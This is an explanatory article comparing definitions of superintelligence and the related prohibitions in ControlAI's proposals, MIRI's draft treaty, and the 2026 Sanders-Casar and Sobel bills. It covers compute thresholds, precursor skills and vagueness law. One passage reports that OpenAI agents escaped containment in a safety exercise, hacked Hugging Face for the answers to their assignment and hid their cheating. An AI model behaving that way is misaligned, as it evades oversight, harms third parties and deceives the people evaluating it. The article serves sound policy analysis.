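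This wording is the easiest to apply of any in the plan and the interview. An examiner can hire the people in the comparison group, employers already pay for the tasks, and the AI only has to outperform the workers slightly. It still needs rules about which workers and jobs to use, and Miotti expects the first versions to be imperfect. It also sets a much lower threshold than superintelligence. Larch, which does better than a typical adult on 97 tasks in 100, would almost certainly meet it. Miotti chose this threshold deliberately because an AI as competent as a person could do AI research, as people can, and he expects very rapid progress from that point on.

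Another commenter on *A Narrow Path* thought the plan's main weakness was its reliance on monitoring large data centres, which does little to stop researchers from finding better algorithms. The remote-worker test partly addresses this problem because it would identify a model that was too capable for its size, but only after someone had trained it. By then, others might be able to copy the method on equally modest hardware. A writer in the online magazine Persuasion thinks that within a few years superintelligence may need so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible.

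In Phase 1, governments would set up an international laboratory called GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development). It could carry out more advanced research than private companies, under tight security, and share the results with member countries once it had shown that they were safe. GUARD would still not be allowed to build superintelligence. Miotti describes the goal as "transformative AI", which would automate labour and speed up science but remain a tool.

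### From the plan to the campaign

In 2025 ControlAI began a lobbying campaign, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, for which it wrote the policy brief as well as draft bills for Britain and the United States. The brief has British, American and country-neutral versions, all of which contain an explicit ban under the heading "No Superintelligent AIs". Under the British version, AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks".

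This prohibition is far broader than one based on the introduction to *A Narrow Path*. It replaces the collective capabilities of all humans with "human intelligence", which could mean a typical person's, and it requires no particular margin. "General tasks" could mean tasks of every kind, or the sort that most people can do. A court that chose the typical person and everyday tasks might find that the ban covered chatbots already in use. If it chose the best human at every task, even Larch would be legal. The brief also describes the problem as AI that can surpass human intelligence "across many domains", which is a different range of tasks.

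The other prohibitions changed as ControlAI shortened them. Wood's list forbids deploying a system without a safety justification, and the brief forbids developing one as well. In ControlAI's country-neutral version, the developer needs a robust argument that the AI will not use the capabilities of concern, which is easier to supply than an argument that it doesn't have them. The same version forbids AIs that are "able to escape" their environments, but the British and American versions forbid only the escape itself. The brief drops the term "found systems" and instead states that AIs should not improve other AIs, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The ban had been limited to such AIs, but the word "particularly" only emphasizes them, so handwritten AI is no longer clearly exempt.

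The American version of ControlAI's A Narrow Path would forbid AI systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which, taken literally, permits only the systems that nobody can show to be safe. The other versions make it obvious that "cannot" is a slip. The American version also contrasts "specialized" AIs, which it presents as good for the economy and the armed forces, with superintelligent ones, which it calls a threat to national security. General-purpose models that are not superintelligent, including most chatbots, belong to neither group, and the licences would have to settle their legal status.

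The brief would leave many of these questions to a board of experts, which could set the thresholds, define the capabilities that require a licence and order a shutdown. The prohibitions would apply even to models below the compute thresholds. In ControlAI's country-neutral version, a developer that broke them could lose its licences, have to delete its systems and face criminal prosecution. Delegation allows the rules to keep up with the technology, but a developer that risks prison will want the board to define "general tasks" before it starts training.

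*The Direct Institutional Plan* adds another qualification by describing ControlAI's aim as a ban on the deliberate development of superintelligence. A company that produced superintelligence by accident would not have broken this ban, so the rules on self-improvement, escape and unbounded systems would have to cover that case. ControlAI now supports a 2026 British bill that has its own definition of superintelligence.

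## What does MIRI's draft treaty forbid?

MIRI's draft treaty is meant to cover accidental development of superintelligence as well as the deliberate development that ControlAI's lobbying campaign asks to ban. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, cite the international protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent but consider its wording too weak to copy. The protocol forbids using or transferring such a laser, but it does not forbid testing one or making one by mistake.

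Article I of MIRI's draft treaty contains two prohibitions. A country that joins must not develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI) "by any means", or try to, and must prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. It must also not engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". The treaty includes this second prohibition because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce a superintelligence. Inspectors need a definition of superintelligence to apply the first prohibition, and the treaty gives one in a single sentence. The list of activities they need to apply the second takes up six articles.

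### Two definitions of superintelligence

The paper's introduction describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". This is similar to the petition's definition but stricter, because "all" allows no exceptions. Article II of the treaty instead defines superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

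The two definitions can give different results for the same system. Alder, the hypothetical AI that has an enormous lead on 60 of 100 tasks and is very bad at the other 40, is not a superintelligence under the introduction's definition. Under Article II, it might qualify if the 60 tasks include virology, hacking and military strategy, but it probably wouldn't if they are mostly mathematics and translation. In principle, an AI could also meet the introduction's definition but not Article II's, because it might be substantially smarter than any individual human at everything and still lose a fight against all eight billion.

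That second case shows that the harm test compares an AI with a group of people, although Article II doesn't name the group. To destroy humanity, an AI would have to overcome everyone who resisted, with all their armies, laboratories and computers, so the comparison is with all people working together. The test covers only one task, destroying humanity, and the AI must outperform people by enough to succeed at it.

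Because Article II says "could", an AI that is able to destroy humanity but does not aim to is still a superintelligence, and so is one that obeys its developers perfectly. The petition's prohibition would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public wanted it, whereas under the treaty even a superintelligence that everyone agreed was safe would remain illegal until the parties amended the text or withdrew. But the ability to destroy humanity has to come from superhuman thinking. Article II would not cover a simple program that controlled a nuclear arsenal, even though it might be able to kill billions of people, because its power would come from the weapons.

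### Why nobody can run the test

Since an examiner can't let an AI try to destroy humanity, she could test whether it can do parts of the task, such as designing a pathogen, breaking into a secure network or persuading strangers to carry out tasks for it. But nobody knows which set of parts is sufficient. She could ask the AI for a complete plan and have experts judge it, though a superintelligence would be better at planning than the experts. Testing the AI in a simulated world would be safer than testing it in the real one, but the result would only be as reliable as the simulation.

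Ordinary testing has weaknesses that make this worse. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists several, including poor elicitation, where testers fail to draw out everything a model can do. A model that does badly on a hacking test may be bad at hacking, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. With most products, the maker can correct for a missed ability later, but here a single miss could be impossible to correct.

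Even a perfect test could come too late, because examiners can only test an AI that already exists, and MIRI warns that a dangerous one may be impossible to contain by then.

### The presumption and the thresholds

A sub-clause of Article II on unauthorised training makes the test unnecessary in most cases. If development breaks the limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation from the treaty's expert agency, the Coalition Technical Body, the parties assume that its aim was superintelligence. An Executive Council would sit above that body, with the United States and China as its initial members, each holding a veto.

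Article II doesn't let a developer rebut the assumption by showing that its aim was harmless. A company that secretly trained an enormous weather model would be treated as though it had been trying to build a superintelligence, and its best protection would have been to ask permission first. That treatment could have serious consequences, because Article XII lets countries act on credible evidence of an attempt to develop superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, lists the possible measures, from trade restrictions and visa bans to targeted cyber or military operations as a last resort.

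A developer that stayed within every limit but still produced a superintelligence would violate Article I, which forbids developing one by any means.

The draft treaty sets separate limits for pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a developer first sets a model's parameters using a very large body of data. Post-training is any later training of the same model, for example to make it follow instructions or solve harder problems. The last column of the table shows how long sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster anyone could own without monitoring, would take to reach each limit.

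| Limit | FLOP | What happens above it | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² | The developer needs approval and accepts monitoring | 7.3 days |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ | Post-training is illegal | 73 days |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ | All training is illegal | 2 years |

The times in the first and last rows come from Scher and colleagues, who assume that the chips work with 8-bit numbers and spend half their time on useful arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on such numbers, so sixteen of them manage

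16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

Chips do arithmetic faster with less precise numbers, such as 8-bit ones, and a developer might have argued that these operations should count for less. Article II prevents this by counting either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Scher and colleagues conclude that an unmonitored cluster could easily reach the lower threshold but that reaching 10²⁴ on one would be impractical. MIRI adds that a two-year run would be unprecedented and might be detected. The middle row is less reassuring, and neither document works it out. Somebody with $500,000 of hardware could download a powerful model trained before the treaty and give it an illegal amount of further training in only ten weeks, without owning enough chips to attract an inspector. The drafters allow for lowering the limit on cluster size,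 perhaps to eight chips, but that would only double the time, and they already doubt that inspectors could reliably find clusters of sixteen.

The scope of the post-training limit is also unclear. Scher and colleagues explain in their commentary that it is meant for models that existed before the treaty. In mid-2025 they counted between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of which anyone could download. Nobody could stop people from using the downloadable models, but governments might stop large modifications. However, Article IV applies the limit to "any post-training run", so it would also cover new models. A developer could then use almost 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train a new model but only a tenth as much on any later run. Articles II and IV also do not specify whether several runs on one model count separately. If they do, a developer could perform ten post-training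 runs just below the limit, although each would need approval because it would exceed 10²² FLOP.

### What approval involves

Before starting a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer has to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve the run in writing. The Coalition Technical Body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. Officials can therefore act on a model's abilities, although models this small did not worry the drafters in 2025. Article XIII also lets the body test new models securely and use the results to update the thresholds.

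The developer may also use only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. The list protects the thresholds, which are meant for the training methods known when the treaty begins. MIRI admits that it is still betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist before the treaty, and that 10²² FLOP is not enough even with anything people invent illegally afterwards.

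### Exemptions for useful AI

Article IV allows the Coalition Technical Body to make carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director considers safe. A carve-out can permit training above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that smaller runs will be approved. None of these activities is exempt automatically. A very large model for reading hospital scans, or a large successor to AlphaFold, would first need a carve-out, which either the United States or China could veto.

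Article VIII gives research a broader exemption, restricting it only if it would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. The first category includes better methods for training general-purpose AI, and the second includes ways to train a model across many scattered computers. The article also restricts work on better AI chips and on manufacturing them. It explicitly permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the work doesn't advance "general cognitive capabilities".

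The permission covers research, but the limits on training still apply. A team looking for new drugs could legally invent a new kind of neural network. The team would need approval to train it with more than 10²² FLOP, and the Coalition Technical Body would first have to add the method to its list.

Some of the permitted fields are very wide. Article VIII lists "scientific discovery" as an example of a specific application, yet an AI that could make discoveries in every science would be extremely general. The proviso about general capabilities would presumably exclude it. But like ControlAI, the treaty has no measure of general capability, so the Coalition Technical Body would have to decide case by case. The Body would also sort restricted research into research that governments must monitor and research that they must ban, along with its funding, teaching and publication.

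The definition of AI itself has no exemptions and covers any computer system whose tasks involve thinking, planning or learning, or acting in "physical, social or cyber domains". Scher and colleagues adapted it from an American bill to protect whistleblowers, where a broad definition does little harm because it only protects more employees. They concede that the same wording in a treaty might cover spellcheckers.

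The treaty's definition of AI is broad enough to include a spellchecker, but this would rarely matter in practice. Calling a spellchecker AI has almost no legal effect when its training uses far less than 10²² FLOP and nobody thinks it could destroy humanity. The definition is deliberately broad in case researchers switch to other methods, so it also covers handwritten programs and systems copied from the structure of a brain. Handwritten AI may have no training run to measure, so FLOP thresholds would do little to restrict it, and the treaty would have to rely on its research rules and Article I instead.

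### How the draft changed

The first version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The November paper kept this version's three thresholds and its definitions of AI and superintelligence, and changed the presumption only by renaming the body that authorises development. It changed the rules around these definitions much more.

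| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | An international agency under a council of 15 countries | A technical body under the United States and China |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal if the agency has not replied, or asked for more time, within 30 days | Legal only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| New training methods | No approved list | Only listed methods above 10²² FLOP |
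| Carve-outs | Two-thirds vote of the council | The technical body decides, subject to veto |
| Application-specific research | No exemption | Permitted and encouraged |
| Research on AI other than machine learning | All of it restricted | Restricted if it would materially advance toward superintelligence |

The November paper is stricter about training than the September draft but more lenient about research. The September draft restricted any improvement to the methods behind frontier models if it made AI more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use. An engineer who found a way to run an existing chatbot more cheaply might have needed official supervision. The November paper restricts only improvements to training that would "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation required.

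Those two adverbs may let through more than the drafters intend. In their commentary, they still describe the restriction as covering all research that might make AI more efficient to train, and they list gradual progress, which they call the "fast grind", among their main reasons for restricting research. A method that saves a developer 10% is not dramatic, but if researchers publish one such method a month, the savings multiply to about threefold in a year, the rate that worries Scher and colleagues. The Coalition Technical Body could tighten the wording or interpret "dramatically" to include a series of small steps.

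The definitions have not changed since. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats the thresholds and the sixteen-chip limit. The version published in the proceedings of an AI safety conference in July 2026 keeps the introduction's definition of superintelligence and refers readers to the November appendix for the treaty's text. It adds a paragraph about the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and Scher and colleagues now present their agreement as a description of what the petition's prohibition could look like in practice. The petition's signatories did not agree to anything so specific. A signatory who had the context paragraph in mind was objecting to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all tasks, and might be surprised that the agreement would prohibit repeating the training of DeepSeek's V3.

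### Is it a mistake to define superintelligence by its outcome?

The lawyer Katalina Hernandez raised the best-known objection to definitions like the one in Article II. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a September 2025 post, she argued that nobody can enforce a law against whatever leads to human extinction until everyone is dead. She was replying partly to *What could a policy banning AGI look like* (2024), which asked whether a fuzzy definition was really a problem when so many laws have one. Hernandez answered that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but could not survive a mistake about which AI systems the ban covers.

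Article II depends on what an AI could do rather than what it has done, so a developer could violate it while everyone was still alive. Taken literally, Hernandez's objection therefore doesn't apply to it. But a prosecutor would need evidence of what the AI could do, and with no safe test, the most convincing evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Her objection is therefore right about a law that contained only the definition.

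MIRI's treaty contains much more than that. When a commenter on Hernandez's post pointed out that proposals such as the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book rely on limits on chips, she agreed that her claim had probably been too broad. She wrote that a hard limit on hardware is imperfect and can be evaded but is "at least tractable". She proposed banning the precursors of a dangerous AI, as nuclear agreements limit quantities of plutonium, and the treaty's thresholds do roughly that.

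Hernandez would choose different precursors, however, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources or systematically deceive people. She expected that policymakers left to themselves would fall back on compute caps, and that companies' lawyers would then find ways to obey the caps while defeating their purpose. The abilities she named are closer to what people fear than a FLOP count is. But they share the weakness of the harm test, because a developer learns that its model can copy itself only after training it. MIRI chose FLOP because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins and an outsider can check it.

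The discussion under her post included a warning about easily measured substitutes. One participant praised the former American ban on assault weapons for identifying guns by model and by features, such as magazines holding more than ten rounds. Another replied that many of the listed features were largely cosmetic and that more powerful hunting rifles had stayed legal, so the ban did little to reduce gun deaths. Training compute is a better guide to danger than a rifle's appearance, because models trained with more compute are generally more capable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes such thresholds as imperfect but among the best available ways to identify models that deserve further scrutiny. MIRI's treaty relies on a threshold for more than that, since it prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with exceptions, instead of subjecting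 it to further scrutiny.

Officials need the treaty's definition of superintelligence when they adjust a threshold, approve a carve-out or add a method to the list, even though inspectors will only count operations. Its phrase "the destruction of humanity" gives officials a clearer idea of what to prevent than a score on cognitive tasks would. They can also cite the definition when they refuse requests to use the treaty for something else. MIRI notes that someone mainly worried about jobs would want thresholds low enough to prevent even slight improvements on current AI, whereas its own aim is to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI. The definition also applies to unforeseen routes to superintelligence that no threshold covers.

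### A ban on more than superintelligence

The treaty would prohibit far more than its definition describes. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in their announcement that it "effectively halts all work that pushes the frontier of general AI capabilities". Training a model to the Strict Threshold cost around a million dollars in 2025, which a small company could easily afford. Few if any people believe that the models that had already passed it could destroy humanity. Critics such as Dean Ball, who expect any workable definition of superintelligence to outlaw things people want, could cite this treaty as evidence.

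Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean forgoing some benefits of AI. They list this among its disadvantages and try to limit the loss by letting people go on using existing models. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard. This comparison is persuasive only to someone who already believes the danger is real. A person who thinks superintelligence is unlikely, or likely to be safe, will mainly notice the lost benefits.

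The exemption for existing models could become the treaty's weakest point. Scher and colleagues thought it acceptable because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to the creation of superintelligence just by running. They warn that an AI able to automate much of AI research would need controls on its use as well as its training, and that such controls would be more intrusive. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the exemption covers any model that exists when the treaty enters into force, unless it already meets the definition in Article II. A government that suspected a model met that definition would still have to apply the harm test.

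## How do the American and British bills of 2026 define superintelligence?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an American bill, uses a harm test much like MIRI's. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Between those dates, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill that ControlAI drafted. Both bills would create crimes, with sentences of up to 20 years in the United States and, in ControlAI's draft, up to life in Britain. Engineers would therefore have to work out from the wording whether their projects were illegal, which nobody needed to do with the petition.

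### Two versions of the American definition

Sanders and Casar gave two definitions in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary issued with the announcement, and a system has to meet only one of them. The first covers any AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers AI that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, "including by overthrowing or undermining" the American government.

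The bill's text seems to be narrower than the summary. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can destroy or disempower humanity. The Associated Press's report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), also has "exceeds" where the summary had "match or exceed".

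| Wording | Comparison group | Task range | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition's context paragraph | All humans | Essentially all | Significant |
| Introduction to *A Narrow Path* | All humans combined | Not stated | Any lead |
| Introduction to MIRI's paper | Humans | All | Substantial |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Unspecified humans | A broad range | None: a tie is enough |
| Bill, as Stan reports it | Unspecified humans | Most | Any lead |

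The most important word in the summary's definition is "match", because it would ban as a superintelligence an AI that is exactly as good as people at every cognitive task. Such an AI is usually called AGI, and the petition would not prohibit it. According to BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, an earlier Senate bill (S. 2604 of July 2025) defined AGI in nearly the same words, as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks.

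Another bill, from 2025, used "match or exceed" to define superintelligence but added two conditions. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the AI would also have to operate on its own for long periods in open-ended environments and potentially be able to modify itself to get around human control. That bill would have the government test AI for superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary leaves out both conditions and adds a prison sentence.

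The summary's phrase "a broad range" is looser than "most" in the reported bill text. Suppose an AI equals the best specialists on 40 of an examiner's 100 tasks, spread over law, medicine, programming and translation, and does badly on the other 60. It would be banned under the summary's wording but not under the reported bill text. Alder, the hypothetical system with an enormous lead on 60 tasks, would be banned under both.

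The clause about easy modification closes a loophole in the three earlier definitions, which would let a developer keep a system legal by leaving it bad at a few tasks, knowing that customers could quickly fix the weakness. But whether a modification is easy depends on who makes it and how much they can spend. Stan's account of the bill's definition doesn't include this clause, so the sponsors may have dropped it.

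The second alternative is easier to meet than MIRI's test, which requires the ability to destroy humanity, because people could lose control of their affairs and all survive. It is closer to what worries the petition's signatories, since the petition's context paragraph mentions losses of freedom and control. The example about the American government stretches the definition further. An AI that ran a very effective propaganda campaign might undermine the government without disempowering humanity, yet the word "including" presents undermining the government as a way of disempowering humanity. A court would probably read the example in light of the phrase before it and exclude ordinary political mischief, though a prosecutor could argue otherwise.

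Because "or" joins the two definitions, the ban would cover any system that meets either one. A version of Alder that had mastered virology and hacking but failed most other tasks would not meet the definition based on the score, but it might still meet the one based on harm. The bill is therefore also over-inclusive wherever either definition is.

### Does the ban already cover models on sale?

The answer depends mostly on which humans the models are compared with. A typical adult can't write working software, translate Finnish into Korean, summarise case law or solve university mathematics problems, and the general-purpose models on sale in late 2026 can do all four. They almost certainly match that adult's performance across a broad range of tasks. They may well exceed it on most tasks too, but a developer could contest that by choosing a list with more tasks that models do badly. The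 developer has a much better case if the comparison is with the best specialist in each field.

The bill treats "advanced" AI separately. Stan reports that it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the level at which ControlAI's brief would require a training licence. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, so a model that fell into both categories would still be banned after the pause ended. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that existed.

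The pause also helps show what the ban means. If every leading model were already a superintelligence, the department would have almost nothing left to charter. American courts try not to interpret one part of a statute in a way that makes another part pointless, and they tend to resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Both principles favour a demanding comparison group, such as the best human experts. If the comparison were with a typical adult, the permanent ban could cover DeepSeek's V3, which might match such a person across a broad range of tasks, even though it was trained with too little computation to count as advanced under the pause.

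Another part of the bill is more likely to cover existing models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban AI systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. A chatbot that can bluff at poker, for example, has some capacity to deceive humans. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

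Sanders's announcement gives that objection some support. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI was testing those agents, so the incident doesn't prove that every product on sale would behave the same way. But a ban on the capacity to deceive wouldn't require proof that a product behaves deceptively. Stan describes one of the traits, self-modification, as a warning sign, which sounds milder than a ban. If Roll Call's description is accurate, the list of precursors is a greater threat to developers of current models than the definition of superintelligence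 is.

### Twenty years in prison

The Supreme Court explained in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) that the American constitution requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids, and to be worded so that it does not encourage arbitrary enforcement. Courts can strike down a law that fails this test as "void for vagueness".

Before a training run, an engineer can calculate whether it will exceed 10²⁵ operations, but not whether the finished model will beat humans in most domains, because the definition doesn't specify which humans or which domains. Two honest experts could draw up different lists of tasks and reach opposite conclusions about the same model, leaving the engineer unsure whether the run would be a crime.

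*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is an awkward precedent for the bill's sponsors. The Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes presented "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide how much risk was too much, all without guidance. A court applying the bill's harm test would similarly have to imagine a war between an AI and humanity and estimate who would win.

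The sponsors could cite the same judgment in reply, because the Court said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, and a finished AI is a real object that experts can examine. Americans can also be imprisoned under other loosely worded laws. The Sherman Act, the main competition law, carries up to ten years in prison for restraints of trade, and in 1913 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that it was too vague to enforce as criminal law. But executives can consult more than a century of decisions about which restraints are illegal, and no such decisions would exist for the first engineer charged with building a superintelligence.

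Requiring proof of intent would solve much of this problem, because someone who sets out to build a mind that surpasses humanity's knows she is doing so, even if the boundary is blurred. Sanders and Casar compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but a superintelligence would be easier to build by mistake, since a training run could produce a more capable system than its developers expected. It would be safer to reserve the long prison sentences for deliberate attempts and for breaches that a developer can check, such as training above 10²⁵ operations during the pause. According to the summary, companies could also face "the corporate death penalty" in addition to fines.

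### Sponsors and critics in Washington

The sponsors have mostly defended the bill by describing the danger. In Roll Call's report, Sanders called it "fairly insane" that the industry doesn't know where AI may go next, and irresponsible to let companies continue if their leaders admit they are losing control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders' office, describes the target as "machines humans cannot control". That is a third idea of superintelligence, since neither alternative in the summary depends on whether people can control the system. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He also argued that no other industry lets companies set voluntary limits based on their own tolerance for risk.

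Cappelletti quotes supporters who work at AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and objects to taking that gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, expects the current path to lead to an existential catastrophe.

Even some people who want strict regulation oppose the ban. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) rejects a permanent, unilateral ban. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the ban wouldn't depend on them. Permanence also makes the definition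 more important, because only Congress could correct one that covered too much. The petition's prohibition could end when its two conditions were met, so an overly broad definition there might do only temporary harm. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

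President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. At the United Nations in September, he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He also said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, so in his usage a ban on superintelligence would be a ban on AI.

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It was still a proposal when Reason magazine criticised it on 19 November. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

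### Sobel's bill and the security of the United Kingdom

The British bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, without comparing AI with humans. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* confirms that ControlAI drew up the bill. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May 2026 or earlier, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The version Sobel introduced in September may differ in its details.

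This threshold is far below MIRI's. The AI only has to be able to endanger one country, not destroy humanity, and it doesn't have to be superhuman at anything. It is also unclear whether the AI must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. If one is enough, an AI that could only disable police communications might qualify, provided a court considered the damage to national security serious.

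ControlAI and Sobel had earlier tried a stricter definition in an amendment described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. It defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", and all three conditions had to hold. An AI that could paralyse the government only when a skilled team directed it would meet the draft bill's definition but not the amendment's. The change makes sense if the bill is meant to guard against a coup as well as AI escaping human control, though few people would call an AI that needs such direction a superintelligence.

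A definition based on security is easier to apply, because officials already assess threats to the armed forces and the police, and they could test whether an AI can break into a copy of a government network. Nobody can run a comparable test for the destruction of humanity. But the result of a security test depends on how good Britain's defences are, and much of that is secret, so a company might have no way of knowing whether its model could render the intelligence services ineffective.

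### Precursor skills

ControlAI's draft avoids this difficulty by listing four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An AI has one of these skills only if it can act with little or no meaningful human direction. Developers commit an offence if they intentionally work towards a superintelligence, and this includes work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. An improvement is material if a relevant expert would consider it meaningful.

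Reckless developers would be guilty too. If their work leads to a material improvement, the court presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence. The prosecutor must still show that the developers didn't properly consider the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable developer would not have. The maximum sentence is life in prison.

The British list prohibits improvements in certain abilities, whereas the American list of precursors, as Roll Call describes it, bans any system that has certain traits. Under the British draft, a company could go on selling a model that already hacks well, but it would risk prosecution for making the next one noticeably better at hacking. Hacking ability tends to improve along with programming ability. The draft addresses this by requiring precautions against skills that transfer, so it might in practice stop most progress in general-purpose AI, including work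 on models far from meeting the definition of superintelligence.

The draft separately bans automated AI research, with the same penalties. This ban is a much more precise version of the one in *A Narrow Path* on AIs that improve other AIs. In 2024 Miotti said only that GPT-4 must not "considerably" help to build GPT-5. The draft instead prohibits an AI from influencing the aims or methods of the research unless a person has specified or approved them before each important stage. An engineer could probably still have a model write code to her own design. Miotti had wanted to allow chip design, but companies that let AI design AI chips might break the ban, because the draft lists specialised hardware as part of AI research. The Home Secretary would have to monitor computing power, but the draft sets no limit on it.

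British law also requires fair notice. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to define crimes clearly enough for people to foresee what is illegal, with a lawyer's help if necessary. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, but they can interpret it narrowly or declare it incompatible with the Convention. Such a declaration leaves the Act in force.

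Under ControlAI's draft, developers would learn much of what the law requires of them from regulations. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions, such as screening training data and not rewarding dangerous behaviour in training, and publish the reasoning behind them. Developers could follow these precautions without deciding what counts as superintelligence. Ignoring them would usually be enough to prove recklessness, but the draft doesn't make following them a complete defence. Parliament would also need to correct the provision setting the fine for ignoring the precautions, which mistakenly refers to the subsection on the Home Secretary's duty to review the assessment behind them.

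### The government's refusal

Sobel's argument for the bill matches its definition. In a PoliticsHome article, Sobel called superintelligence a national security threat and argued that delaying international talks makes it more likely that people will lose control of AI. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that a cross-party group of MPs and peers made a similar case to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September. The group, which included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement.

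The government responded that the bill is not the right approach, which could be an objection to the definition, to the life sentences, or to Britain legislating before other countries do. Without the government's support, the bill has little chance. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them. The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate its principles, was set for 13 November.

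## Would the definitions catch AlphaFold, game engines and other narrow systems?

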